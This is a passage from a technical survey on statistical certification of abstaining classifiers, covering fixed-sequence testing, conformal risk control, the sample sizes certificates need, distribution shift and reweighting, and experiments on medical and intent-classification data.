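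The developer can apply the Bonferroni correction here, but can often avoid dividing the 5% among the thresholds by using fixed-sequence testing. The developer tests the strictest threshold first, moves to looser ones in a fixed order, and stops at the first failure, using the full 5% for each test. A false certificate requires the first unsafe threshold on the list to pass, and that test has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the overall chance of a false certificate is also at most 5%.

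For the scan tool, suppose the limit is 4.5% and the list is 0.95, 0.80 and 0. The first test gives an upper bound of 2.1% and passes. The second gives 4.2% and also passes. The third fails because 8% of all labels are wrong, so the developer can certify 0.80. With the search algorithm's tenfold division, the same data would have given an upper bound of 4.9% for 0.80, which would have failed.

Fixed-sequence testing can also stop too early. If the list begins at a threshold that only 40 calibration scans reach, the test fails even with no errors, because certifying a 4.5% limit requires at least 66 answers. The procedure stops there, and the developer can't certify any threshold. In their ImageNet experiment, Angelopoulos and his co-authors left out thresholds with fewer than 25 answered cases. They also describe a version that starts at several points on the list and splits the permitted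 chance of failure among them.

*Learn then Test* can enforce several error limits at once, which suits medicine because some errors are more serious than others. At a threshold of 0.80, the scan tool labels 746 scans "normal", and 10 of them are urgent. The exact upper confidence bound on that error rate is about 2.3%. A hospital could require both a selective error under 5% and an error rate under 2.5% among "normal" labels, and certify a threshold only if it passes the tests for both limits. Using two tests requires no further correction, because an unsafe threshold breaks at least one limit and has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that limit.

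### Limits that hold only on average

The binomial methods give a limit on the error rate that holds with high probability over the draw of the calibration sample. Conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee, that the loss stays within the target on average over such draws.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start with a loss for each case that never rises when the threshold becomes stricter. Joint error qualifies because an answered error has a loss of 1, everything else has a loss of 0, and raising the threshold can turn errors into abstentions but cannot add errors. The method adds one imaginary case with the worst possible loss to the calibration data, then picks the loosest threshold that keeps the average loss within the target. With 1,000 calibration scans and a target of 2.5% for joint error, (errors + 1)/1,001 must not exceed 2.5%. That allows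 up to 24 errors, which the tool reaches at a threshold of 0.80.

The proof resembles the rank argument for prediction sets. If the developer knew the loss of the new scan, they could choose a threshold at which the average loss over all 1,001 scans met the target. The new scan is equally likely to be any one of the 1,001, so its expected loss would meet the target too. The developer does not know this loss, so they assume it is as large as possible. This leads to a threshold at least as strict, and a stricter threshold cannot raise the loss.

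Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that this average, like the one for prediction sets, is taken over both the calibration sample and the new case. In an experiment on images of gut polyps, the target was to miss no more than 10% of polyp pixels on average. The researchers calibrated on 1,000 images and checked the result on 781 others. Over 1,000 random splits, the mean miss rate was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. If the results were roughly normal, about 45% of the splits went over 10%. Some of that variation comes from the finite test sets, but a single hospital could easily have a miss rate above 10%.

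A limit that holds with high probability is looser than one that holds on average. For 24 joint errors in 1,000 scans, the exact 95% limit is about 3.4%, while conformal risk control guarantees 2.5% on average. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) gives a construction that improves any valid procedure for the average limit, though the result is still a limit on expected loss.

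### Joint error and selective error

Conformal risk control can easily bound joint error, the share of all cases that a tool answers incorrectly, but a tool can meet a joint limit just by abstaining more. If it answers 10% of cases, a joint limit of 5% allows half of its answers to be wrong.

A developer can convert a joint limit into a selective one by also certifying a minimum answer rate. For the 1,000 scans, if each bound has a 2.5% chance of failure, the joint error is at most about 3.6% and the answer rate is at least about 77%. Dividing the first bound by the second gives a selective error of at most 4.6%. The direct binomial limit of 4.2% is tighter, so the conversion is useful only when a method can't bound selective error directly.

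Conformal risk control can fail when applied directly to selective error, because raising the threshold can increase that error. If a tool gets 3 of 100 answers wrong, and a slightly higher threshold removes one right answer, the error rate rises from 3/100 to 3/99. *Conformal Risk Control* includes a proof that, for losses that can rise in this way, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target.

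Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, keeps an average guarantee by assigning a loss of 1 to a wrong answer, 0 to a right answer, and the target α to an abstention. The average loss is at most α exactly when selective error is at most α. These losses are equivalent to Chow's, with an abstention counted as α errors. Chow minimised the average loss, but here it only has to be no higher than α, the loss from abstaining on every case.

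The proof depends on stability, meaning how much the loss changes when one case is added to or removed from the calibration data. Angelopoulos adds a correction for this, which he estimated at 0.006 in an ImageNet test with 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90% among answers. Accuracy was just below 90% without the correction and slightly above it with the correction. *Learn then Test*, set to allow a 10% chance of failure, was much more cautious and more variable.

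The new method therefore answers more cases, but it has two weaknesses as a basis for certificates. First, Angelopoulos estimates the correction by resampling the calibration data and leaves to future work a proof that this estimate is reliable. Second, the correction applies to the average loss over all cases, including abstentions, so we have to divide it by the answer rate to find its effect on selective error. For a tool that answers one case in ten, a correction of 0.6 points becomes 6 points.

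Xu and colleagues address a different problem, that choosing which cases to answer breaks exchangeability. Their method sets the threshold for answering from the confidence scores of the calibration cases and the new case together, treating them all alike. The answered cases then remain exchangeable, so conformal risk control works on them. The tool may still return several labels for an answered case, so the guarantee limits how often the set of labels misses the true one. This guarantee holds on average, and the method needs a new threshold for each new case. A faster version reuses one threshold, and its guarantee holds with high probability. For a 1% target, the first version needs at least 99 answered calibration cases.

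### Choosing from a batch

Some decisions concern a whole batch of cases. A drug company may have thousands of compounds and want a shortlist in which few are duds. The usual goal is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of wrong choices on the shortlist.

Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, show that prediction sets do not bound the error rate among answered cases. They used a deep learning model to look for compounds active against HIV in a dataset where only 3% were. They shortlisted every compound whose prediction set contained only "active". About 80% of the shortlist was inactive at 90% coverage, and more than 35% was still inactive at 99% coverage.

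Their own method compares each new case with the calibration cases that would have been mistakes. Suppose a hospital wants to clear scans as "normal" from a batch of 500, with a false discovery rate of 1%. To get a new scan's p-value, a simple version of the method counts the urgent calibration scans that looked at least as normal, adds one, and divides by 1,001. If there were two, the p-value is 3/1,001, or about 0.3%, so we would expect about 1.5 urgent scans in the batch to look this normal. For those to make up no more than 1% of the cleared scans, the hospital must clear at least 150. The method uses a procedure by Benjamini and Hochberg to find the longest list that satisfies this condition.

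Jin and Candès mention a use in health care, where software filters out low-risk patients and doctors examine the rest. The guarantee is again an average, this time over batches and calibration samples. Selecting nothing counts as making no errors, so a procedure could select nothing half the time, get 10% of its selections wrong the other half, and still have a false discovery rate of 5%.

| Method | What it limits | How the limit holds |
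|---|---|---|
| Binomial bound at a fixed threshold | Selective error | With a stated probability |
| *Learn then Test* | Selective error, or several error rates at once | With a stated probability |
| *Conformal Risk Control* | Joint error, or another loss that cannot rise with the threshold | On average |
| Jin and Candès | Share of wrong choices in a selected batch | On average |

The high-probability methods best suit a regulator who wants assurance about one vendor's tool in one population, because the vendor calibrates that tool on only one sample.

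### How many cases a certificate needs

The sample needed to establish a limit on the error rate is smallest when it contains no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of no errors in *n* answers would be 0.99 to the power *n*, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 299. Establishing a 1% limit with 95% confidence therefore takes 299 answered cases if all are correct, and a 0.1% limit takes 2,995. For the 1% limit, one error raises the requirement to 473 and two raise it to 628. Abstentions do not count towards these totals, so a tool that answers 80% of cases needs about 374 labelled cases to produce 299 answers.

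A developer who collects only the minimum of 299 answered cases will probably fail, even with a good tool. If the true error rate is 0.5%, half the limit, the chance of no errors in those cases is only 22%. To have an 80% chance of passing, the developer needs about 1,940 answered cases, of which up to 12 can be wrong.

Priye and colleagues focus on this chance of passing in *Available Guardrails*. They compute it in two steps. First, they use the number of answered cases, the limit and the confidence level to find the largest number of errors that still passes. Then they use the true error rate to calculate how likely the tool is to make no more errors than that. With a limit of 10% and 95% confidence, a sample of 179 answers allows 11 errors. A tool with a true error rate of 5% makes about 9 errors on average and passes about 80% of the time.

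If the certificate covers several groups, such as age bands, Priye and colleagues divide the 5% chance of failure equally among them. The table shows how many answered cases are needed for an 80% chance of certifying each group at a target precision of 90%, or a selective error of at most 10%.

| Groups | True selective error | Answered cases per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 | 179 |
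| 5 | 5% | 287 | 1,435 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 | 22,500 |
| 500 | 5% | 600 | 300,000 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 | 670,350 |

Going from one group to fifty multiplies the requirement for each group by 2.5. Raising the true error from 5% to 9%, which shrinks the margin below the 10% limit from 5 percentage points to 1, multiplies the requirement by 30.

Random variation in an observed error rate shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so the developer needs 25 times as many cases to detect a margin one fifth as wide. The slightly greater variation at a 9% error rate accounts for the rest of the increase. Adding groups only makes each test stricter. With one group, the observed error rate has to fall about 1.6 standard deviations below the limit, and with fifty groups about 3.1. For a fixed margin, the number of cases needed per group grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of groups.

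The total still grows quickly, because each group needs its own cases. If each group has an 80% chance of passing, about 10 of the 50 will typically fail. Raising the chance that all 50 pass to 80% would take about 900 answered cases per group instead of 450.

Priye and colleagues found that giving more of the 5% to groups close to passing raised the share of cases under a certificate by 3.8 points on average when they knew the true error rates, and by 1.1 points when they had to estimate them. Merging groups saves more cases, but they warn against merging groups that the law or fairness requires a developer to keep separate. They also tested certificates on populations that differ from the certified one.

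The developer can widen the margin by having the model abstain more often. Priye and colleagues tried this kind of certification on a skin-lesion classifier with 86% accuracy. They could certify it to answer every case at a target precision of 80%, but only 52% of cases on average at a target of 90%.

The hospital with the scan tool faces the same choice. Suppose the true selective error is 3% at a threshold of 0.80 and 1% at 0.95, and the regulator sets a limit of 4%. To have an 80% chance of certifying the 0.80 threshold, the hospital needs about 2,200 answered cases, which takes about 2,750 labelled scans. For the same chance at 0.95, it needs fewer than 400 labelled scans, but the tool would then answer only half of its cases. With the 1,000 scans it has, the hospital would have only about a 40% chance of certifying the 0.80 threshold.

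## Theory: what remains of a guarantee when the data change

A hospital might certify its scan tool on one group of patients in January and use it on another in June. The calculations above assume that both groups come from the same population, and each proof has a step that fails if they do not.

For prediction sets, that step is the claim that the new scan's score is equally likely to hold any rank. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, isolate it by supposing we know all 100 scores, 99 from calibration and one new, but not which one is new. If the scans are exchangeable, each score has a 1 in 100 chance of being the new one. If the June patients are harder to diagnose, the new scan is more likely to have one of the high scores, and the chance that it ranks 90th or lower drops below 90%. Conformal risk control relies on the same step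 when it treats the new scan as equally likely to be any of 1,001 scans.

The binomial bound requires every answered case to have the same chance of being wrong, in calibration and in use. If that chance was 3% in January and is 8% in June, the limit of 4.2% is still correct for January but does not apply to June. *Learn then Test* fails for the same reason. Chow's rule requires the true probability of each label, which changes when urgent scans become more common.

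### Three kinds of shift

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, formally define two kinds of shift for an input *x* and a right answer *y*. A covariate shift leaves the probability of *y* given *x* unchanged. A label shift leaves the probability of *x* given *y* unchanged. In a concept shift, the probability of *y* given *x* changes in a way that isn't a label shift. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, call this conditional shift.

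| Shift | What changes | Medical example | Lending example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | The inputs | A hospital scans more patients over 80, but a given image means what it did before | A bank attracts more students, who repay as often as earlier applicants with the same files |
| Label | How often each outcome occurs | Pneumonia becomes three times as common but looks the same on X-rays | Forged applications rise from 1% to 3% of the total but look the same as before |
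| Concept | What a given input implies | Doctors reclassify small bleeds from "normal" to "urgent" | Interest rates rise, and borrowers with the same files default more often |

A label shift also changes what an input implies, since a faint shadow is more likely to be a bleed where bleeds are common. But a developer who knows the new frequencies can use Bayes' rule to correct for the shift. Podkopaev and Ramdas consider label shift a reasonable assumption in medicine, because diseases cause symptoms. The assumption is less reasonable for loan defaults, because a default comes after the application and so does not cause its contents.

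### One tool at two hospitals

Suppose a tool correctly labels 95% of the urgent scans it answers (its sensitivity) and 95% of the normal scans it answers (its specificity). The table shows the results at two hospitals that differ only in the share of answered scans that are urgent.

| Per 1,000 answered scans | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent in fact | 200 (20%) | 20 (2%) |
| Urgent scans labelled "urgent" | 190 | 19 |
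| Normal scans labelled "urgent" | 40 | 49 |
| Share of "urgent" labels that are right | 190/230 = 82.6% | 19/68 = 27.9% |
| Selective error | 50/1,000 = 5% | 50/1,000 = 5% |

The positive predictive value, the share of "urgent" labels that are right, falls by two thirds from Hospital A to Hospital B, although the model and threshold are the same. The selective error stays at 5%, so a certificate that limits only selective error would hold at both hospitals, even though nearly three quarters of the "urgent" labels at Hospital B would be wrong. A separate limit on the share of "urgent" labels that are wrong, certified at Hospital A, would fail at Hospital B.

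Label shift can change the answer rate too. At a threshold of 0.80, the scan tool in the earlier example answered 50 of 100 urgent scans and 750 of 900 normal ones. If half the scans were urgent, it would answer about 67% of all scans instead of 80%.

If the shift is a label shift, Hospital B can calculate its frequency of urgent scans without labelling any by hand. The tool marks 6.8% of the answered scans "urgent". If *π* is the true share, then 0.95*π* + 0.05(1 − *π*) = 0.068, which gives *π* = 2%.

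### Reweighting the calibration data

When only the inputs have changed, Tibshirani and colleagues restore the guarantee by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new population. The weight *w*(*x*) is the likelihood ratio, which is how common the input *x* is in the new population divided by how common it was in the old one.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 calibration patients were under 65, but the hospital now sees equal numbers of younger and older patients. If nothing else about the patients has changed, each younger patient's scan gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each older patient's scan gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. To set the threshold, the software sorts the conformal scores and adds up normalised weights until they reach 90%. For calibration case *i* and a new input *x*, the normalised weight is

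*w*(*x*ᵢ) / (*w*(*x*₁) + … + *w*(*x*ₙ) + *w*(*x*)).

The new case's true score is unknown, so its weight goes to an infinitely high score. The earlier argument then works with unequal chances. The weights are unequal because, among the 1,001 scans, an older patient's scan is four times as likely as a younger patient's to be the new one.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighting on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wings, with a coverage target of 90%. Over 5,000 random splits of the data, the prediction sets' average coverage was 90.2% without a shift and 82.2% after they shifted the inputs. Weighting with the true ratios raised average coverage on the shifted data to 90.8%.

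Nobody knows the true ratios, but a developer can estimate them from unlabelled cases by training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability *p* of being new, the input's weight is *p*/(1 − *p*), up to a constant that cancels. Weights estimated this way gave 91.0% coverage in the wing data, which had only five input variables. Estimating the ratios for whole images is much harder. If the new hospital scans children and the old one never did, the ratio for children's scans is infinite and reweighting cannot help.

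Weighting also makes the calibration sample less informative. A common rule of thumb puts its effective size at the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, which in the age example is 640 instead of 1,000. A few very large weights can make the worst-case bounds much looser. In an example from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), the weight is about 21 in one region and 0.99 elsewhere, which implies that the region contains only about one calibration case in 2,000. Yet any bound scaled by the largest weight is as loose as if the whole calibration set were 21 times smaller.

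A developer can extend the idea to selective error with rejection sampling, which keeps each calibration case with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight. In the age example, this keeps all 200 older patients and about 200 of the 800 younger ones, so the hospital loses about 60% of its labelled data. If the weights are right, the remaining 400 or so scans are like draws from the new population, and the exact binomial calculation applies to the ones the model answers.

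For label shift, Podkopaev and Ramdas weight each case by the ratio of its label's frequency in the new population to its frequency in the old one. If urgent scans go from 10% to 25% of the total, they get a weight of 2.5 and normal scans get 0.83. The guarantee is exact when these ratios are known. When the ratios are estimated, Podkopaev and Ramdas prove it only in the limit of large samples. Calibrating each label separately, as in Mondrian conformal prediction, avoids the weights. Sets that contain the true label for at least 90% of urgent scans and at least 90% of normal ones will also contain it for at least 90% of any mixture of the two, though the positive predictive value still changes with the mixture.

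### How much coverage a shift can cost

Without a correction, set coverage can fall by at most the total variation distance between the two populations, as *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes. This distance is the largest difference in any event's probability between the populations. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. The bound holds because "the set contains the true label" is an event.

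If urgent scans go from 10% to 25% of the total and nothing else changes, the distance is 15 percentage points, and 90% coverage cannot fall below 75%. The actual loss may be much smaller. If the sets miss 9% of normal scans and 19% of urgent ones, coverage falls only from 90% to 88.5%.

By the same reasoning, selective error can rise by at most the distance divided by the old answer rate. If a tool has a selective error of 3% and an answer rate of 80%, a shift of 5 points could raise its selective error to 3% + 5%/0.80 = 9.25%.

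Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a bound that also covers gradual drift, where every calibration case may come from a slightly different population. The developer fixes a weight *w*ᵢ between 0 and 1 for each case in advance, and the loss of coverage is at most

(*w*₁*d*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*d*ₙ) / (1 + *w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ),

where *d*ᵢ measures how much the distribution of the whole data sequence changes when calibration case *i* and the new case swap places. For independent cases, *d*ᵢ is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of those two cases. If all the weights are 1, this is a bound for ordinary conformal prediction.

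Giving older cases smaller weights lowers the bound when the population drifts. A developer might give the latest case a weight of 0.99, the one before it 0.99², and so on. The total weight then never exceeds 99, however long the record is, so the method cannot exclude any label at a target miss rate below 1%. Unlike estimated likelihood ratios, fixed weights keep the full guarantee if nothing has changed.

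Using the bound requires knowing the distances, and *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* calls it impractical to estimate total variation without the two populations' probability densities. Barber and colleagues say that their result is meaningless when the bound is very large, and that users need some prior knowledge of how the data are likely to change. They also show that comparing the conformal scores instead of the full data is enough, and that this can give a much smaller distance. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces total variation with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is often smaller still. But each score depends on the true label, so estimating either distance between score distributions directly requires labelled cases from the new population.

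### Adjusting as outcomes arrive

If labels keep arriving, a system can correct itself. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, change the working miss rate after every case:

new rate = old rate + *γ* × (target − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the last set left out the true label and 0 otherwise, and *γ* is the step size. With a 10% target and the step size of 0.005 that they used, a miss lowers the rate by 0.45 percentage points and makes the next set larger. A success raises it by 0.05 points, so nine successes cancel one miss.

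The proof requires no assumption about how the data arise. If the working rate falls below zero, the sets include every label and cannot miss, so the rate comes back up. If it rises above one, the sets are empty and always miss, so it comes back down. Since the rate stays between −*γ* and 1 + *γ*, the proportion of misses must approach the target as cases accumulate. If the working rate starts at 10%, the average miss rate after *T* cases is within 181/*T* of the target, which is 18 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 1.8 points after 10,000.

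Gibbs and Candès used the method to predict the volatility of share prices. During the 2008 financial crisis, prediction ranges with a fixed miss rate failed to cover the volatility of shares in Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, while the adaptive ranges kept their miss rate near the target.

Share prices suit this method because the outcome is known the next day. A mortgage lender may wait years for a default, and by then it will have applied the old threshold to thousands of newer loans. A long-run average also gives individuals little protection. Needlessly large sets in April can offset a run of misses in March without helping the March patients. A program that ignored the data and returned every label nine times out of ten, and an empty set otherwise, would have the same long-run average.

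*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for shorter periods. It drops three assumptions behind an earlier result of this kind, including that the size of the shift is known and that nobody refits the model. Its bound on local coverage still requires the scores and their estimated quantiles to behave smoothly. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) presents a method that adapts faster by revising earlier predictions, but its guarantee is also a long-run average.

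These methods control how often a prediction set misses the right answer. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, instead control a language model's selective error, the share of the answers it gives that are wrong. The only feedback is whether users approved of those answers. For each question, their algorithm draws a confidence threshold at random from a list, favouring thresholds that have done well so far. If the model answered with a confidence of 0.83 and the user marked the answer wrong, every threshold up to 0.83 would have let that answer through, so the algorithm updates all of them.

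The guarantee limits excess errors, the wrong answers beyond the permitted share of all answers. After *T* questions, their expected number is at most a constant times √*T*, even if an adversary picks each question after seeing all the earlier answers. Suppose the constant is 1 and the target is 5%. If the model answers 8,000 of 10,000 questions, the bound allows 400 + 100 wrong answers, a selective error of 6.25%. If it answers only 1,000, the bound allows 50 + 100, or 15%. The guarantee also requires users to mark answers correctly, but a patient who approves of a diagnosis may not know whether it is right.

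### What unlabelled data cannot show

Labels often arrive late or not at all. Monitoring the inputs instead can detect a new scanner or an older patient population, but it cannot detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

Two hospitals can receive scans from the same distribution while their doctors disagree about whether small bleeds are urgent. Anything we compute from the scans alone, including the tool's confidence scores and its answer rate, then has the same distribution at both hospitals. An alarm based on these scans that goes off 5% of the time at the first hospital therefore also goes off 5% of the time at the second, even if the tool is wrong about every small bleed there. Collecting more unlabelled scans does not make the alarm any more likely to detect these errors.

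The tool's abstentions give no protection either, because they depend on the same inputs. Podkopaev and Ramdas call it hopeless to reason about uncertainty in a new population without information about the type of shift. Someone has to label new cases to find this kind of concept shift, which is one reason to give certificates an expiry date.

### Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

If the labelling rule stays the same, abstention can provide a guarantee that holds however the inputs change. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) calls this PQ learning, after the old population P and the new one Q. Its example of a dangerous change is the arrival of COVID-19. A system trained on lung scans from before 2019 may miss abnormalities due to the disease because it has never seen any.

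The learner gets labelled cases from P and unlabelled cases from Q. It must produce a classifier that abstains on few cases from P and has a low joint error on Q. The learner needs the unlabelled cases because any imperfect classifier gets some input wrong, and Q could consist of copies of that input. A single copy might look ordinary, but a cluster of copies among the unlabelled cases is suspicious.

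Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, starts from a known family of possible rules.

1. Train a classifier on the labelled cases.
2. Look for a rival rule in the family that agrees with the classifier on all the labelled cases but disagrees with it on many of the new ones.
3. Abstain wherever the two disagree.
4. Repeat until no rival disagrees on more than a small fraction *ε* of the new cases, counting only those the classifier still answers.

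Rejectron assumes that the true rule belongs to the family. If the classifier still answered more than *ε* of the new cases wrongly, the true rule would be a suitable rival, and the search would have continued. Since Rejectron never abstains on a labelled training case, it should abstain on few other cases from P. El-Yaniv and Wiener's error-free strategy abstains wherever any two fitting rules disagree, which can be everywhere. Rejectron abstains less because it ignores disagreements that affect few of the new cases.

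The guarantee requires a lot of data. Let *d* be the VC dimension of the family, a measure of its flexibility, let *n* be the number of labelled cases and also of unlabelled ones, and let *δ* be the permitted chance of failure. Rejectron then abstains on at most a share *ε*\* of P and has a joint error of at most 2*ε*\* on Q, where

*ε*\* = √(8*d* ln(2*n*)/*n*) + 8 ln(16/*δ*)/*n*.

With *d* = 10, a million cases of each kind and 95% confidence, *ε*\* is 3.4%, so the joint error is at most 6.8%. Modern neural networks are far more flexible than a family with *d* = 10. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, for some families, no method can give the same guarantee with substantially fewer labelled cases.

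The guarantee does not ensure that the tool answers many cases from Q. The tool's abstention rate can be higher on Q than on P by as much as the total variation distance between the two distributions. If it answers few cases from Q, its selective error can be high even if its joint error stays within the limit.

Real labels also rarely follow a perfect rule. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) improved the error bound for this case, but the new bound still divides the training error by the permitted abstention rate. If the best rule in the family is wrong on 1% of training cases and the tool may abstain on 5% of P, the bound on joint error is at least 2%/0.05 = 40%.

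Computing time is another obstacle. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proved that abstaining case by case is computationally equivalent to a task that sounds easier, accepting or rejecting a whole new population. Without assumptions about P, both are at least as hard as a classic learning problem for which no efficient algorithm was known, even for linear classifiers. An efficient method exists for linear classifiers if the learner can ask for the labels of cases it chooses. Chandrasekaran and colleagues instead get faster algorithms by assuming that P has a known, convenient form, such as a normal distribution.

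*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends the approach to sequences of decisions, such as treatment for sepsis. The system imitates an expert. It compares its actions with those of selected alternative policies that fit the expert's recorded decisions equally well, and stops as soon as one of them would act differently. To select these policies, it needs records of the situations the same expert encountered in the new setting, but not the expert's decisions there.

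Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using PQ learning where the training data under-represent some groups, because the model would abstain mainly on those groups. They recommend collecting more diverse data, or in some cases not using machine learning at all.

### Outcomes that nobody records

In lending, the calibration data may be unrepresentative even before anything changes, because a lender sees repayment only for the applicants it approved. Suppose it approved 600 of 1,000 applicants and 5% of those 600 defaulted, while 20% of the other 400 would have defaulted. A tool that predicts "will repay" for everyone has an error rate of 5% on the lender's records and 11% on all applicants. This selective labels problem also arises in hospitals, which know the result of a blood test only for patients whose doctors ordered it. Once the tool helps decide who gets a loan or a test, it also affects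 which outcomes are recorded for its next calibration.

Ulichney and Coston estimate how a fixed model will perform in a new population when the old records are filtered in this way. The simplest version of their method multiplies each recorded loss by the likelihood ratio and divides it by the chance that the outcome was recorded. If a type of patient is twice as common in the new hospital, and the old hospital recorded outcomes for a quarter of such patients, each recorded case counts 2/0.25 = 8 times.

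Weights this large make the estimate unstable. Their full estimator therefore predicts the model's loss for each patient in the new population, averages these predictions, and uses the weighted records only to correct the average. Small errors in the predictions and in the weights then largely cancel out of the result. If the loss is joint error, a hospital could estimate selective error by dividing this result by the tool's answer rate, which it can count without labels. But the confidence intervals are valid only for large samples, whereas the binomial bound is exact for any sample size.

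The method makes four assumptions:

- Among people with the same recorded features, whether the outcome was recorded has nothing to do with what it was.
- The relation between features and outcomes is the same in both populations.
- Every type of person had some chance of having their outcome recorded.
- No type of person is vastly more common in the new population than in the old one.

Ulichney and Coston note that the first two cannot be tested directly from the observed data. The first fails if a loan officer refuses applicants who seem evasive in an interview and the file does not mention the evasiveness. Approved applicants will then repay more often than refused applicants with identical files would have.

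They tested the estimator on intensive-care records from several American hospitals, using one hospital's data to predict a model's error at three others with different patients. With simulated outcomes, where they knew the true error, their estimator had the least bias at all three. Its typical total error was among the lowest, though at one hospital the results were too uncertain to rank the methods. With real blood-test results, the true error was unknown, but for one marker of heart failure the uncorrected error rate was well below their estimate at two of the three hospitals. In further simulations they broke the assumptions one at a time. When an unrecorded factor influenced both the outcome and whether the outcome was recorded, or when the relation between features and outcomes changed, every method they tried, including their own, became more biased as the violation grew.

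## Experiments: abstaining classifiers under changed data and across groups

A shift in the data can push selective error above its guaranteed limit, but the proofs do not show how much damage this does in practice. That depends largely on whether the tool's confidence drops on the cases it has started to get wrong. Researchers have tested this by deliberately changing the data.

### How far abstention falls short of the ideal

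An ideal selective classifier would drop all its wrong answers before any right ones. The invented scan tool labels 92% of scans correctly, so with ideal abstention it could answer 92% of them without an error. If it answered 95%, at best 96.8% of its answers (92/95) would be right. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call the shortfall from this ideal the selective classification gap. At a threshold of 0.80, the scan tool answers 80% of scans and gets 97% of those right. The ideal is 100%, so its gap is 3 percentage points.

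They attribute the gap to five sources. Some cases are ambiguous even for the best possible classifier. The model may be too simple for the task. Its confidence score may rank wrong answers above right ones. A small test sample makes the threshold and the measured accuracy imprecise. Finally, training may not reach the best fit, or the data may shift. It is hard to tell how much of a gap each source causes because they interact. For example, a larger model often improves both accuracy and ranking.

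Ambiguous questions can greatly widen the gap between a model's accuracy and the ideal. Rabanser and Papernot tested a small language model, Gemma 3 4B, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. Averaged over all answer rates, its accuracy was 10.7 points below the ideal. When questions were ranked by how well people and models agreed on them, the average gap was 1.8 points on the easiest quarter and 31.6 points on the noisiest. The ideal does not account for ambiguity, so no confidence score could have closed all of the larger gap.

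Better calibration helps little, because the usual corrections leave the scores in the same order. Temperature scaling, the most widely used correction, is a partial exception. It divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities, which can reorder cases only when there are three or more labels. In one worked example, raising the constant from 1 to 3 lowers one input's top probability from 57.6% to 41.1% and another's from 51.2% to 42.8%, reversing their order. Rabanser notes in his thesis that such reversals are rare in practice.

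Experiments on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, support this. Temperature scaling made the stated confidence of three different networks more accurate but barely changed their gaps. A deep ensemble, which averaged the outputs of five separately trained networks, narrowed the gap most because the averaged score ranks cases in a different order.

To check whether a better order is possible, a developer can also train a small second network to predict errors from the classifier's internal features. If these predictions beat the classifier's own confidence, the confidence score omits useful information contained in those features. The second network added little on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, but on a dataset of 196 types of car it improved on every method except the ensemble.

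Rabanser and Papernot then changed the test data. CIFAR-10C contains images corrupted in one of 15 ways, such as blur, snow or heavy compression, at five levels of severity. Camelyon17 contains images of tissue that may include tumour, and its test images come from a different hospital system than the training images. The gap widened as the changes grew more severe.

Lower accuracy also lowers the ideal, so a widening gap means that the ranking got worse too, and the tool was not abstaining on enough of its new errors. Camelyon17 is the most relevant of these tests for medicine, because the change of hospital was real. But it covers only one such change, which Rabanser and Papernot present as a curve, and it gives no error rate that a regulator could apply elsewhere. Their measure also treats a missed tumour and a false alarm as equally bad.

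### Repairing a certificate after a shift

Priye and colleagues tested repairs on CLINC, a dataset of requests to a virtual assistant. The classifier has to work out what the user wants, and some requests are out of scope, meaning they match nothing on its list. The certificates had a target precision (the share of answers that are right) of 90%. The researchers trained five models and repeated each test 30 times per model.

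Out-of-scope requests made up 6.25% of the original evaluation data. When the researchers raised that share to 30%, a label shift, precision at the old threshold fell to 75.3%. They also simulated a concept shift by turning some confident correct answers into errors without changing the requests.

| Shift | Repair | Precision | Answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% out of scope | Reweighting with the exact ratios | 93.5% | 45.5% |
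| 30% out of scope | Reweighting with estimated ratios | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| 5% concept shift | Recalibrating on new labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| 10% concept shift | Recalibrating on new labels | No certificate | 0% |

Exact reweighting worked, as the theory predicts, but the tool then answered fewer than half of the requests. This may be partly because rejection sampling discards data. To raise the out-of-scope share from 6.25% to 30%, a developer can keep every out-of-scope case but only about one in six of the others, which removes nearly four fifths of the calibration sample. With estimated ratios, the tool answered more requests but missed the 90% target, and most deployers would have to rely on such estimates.

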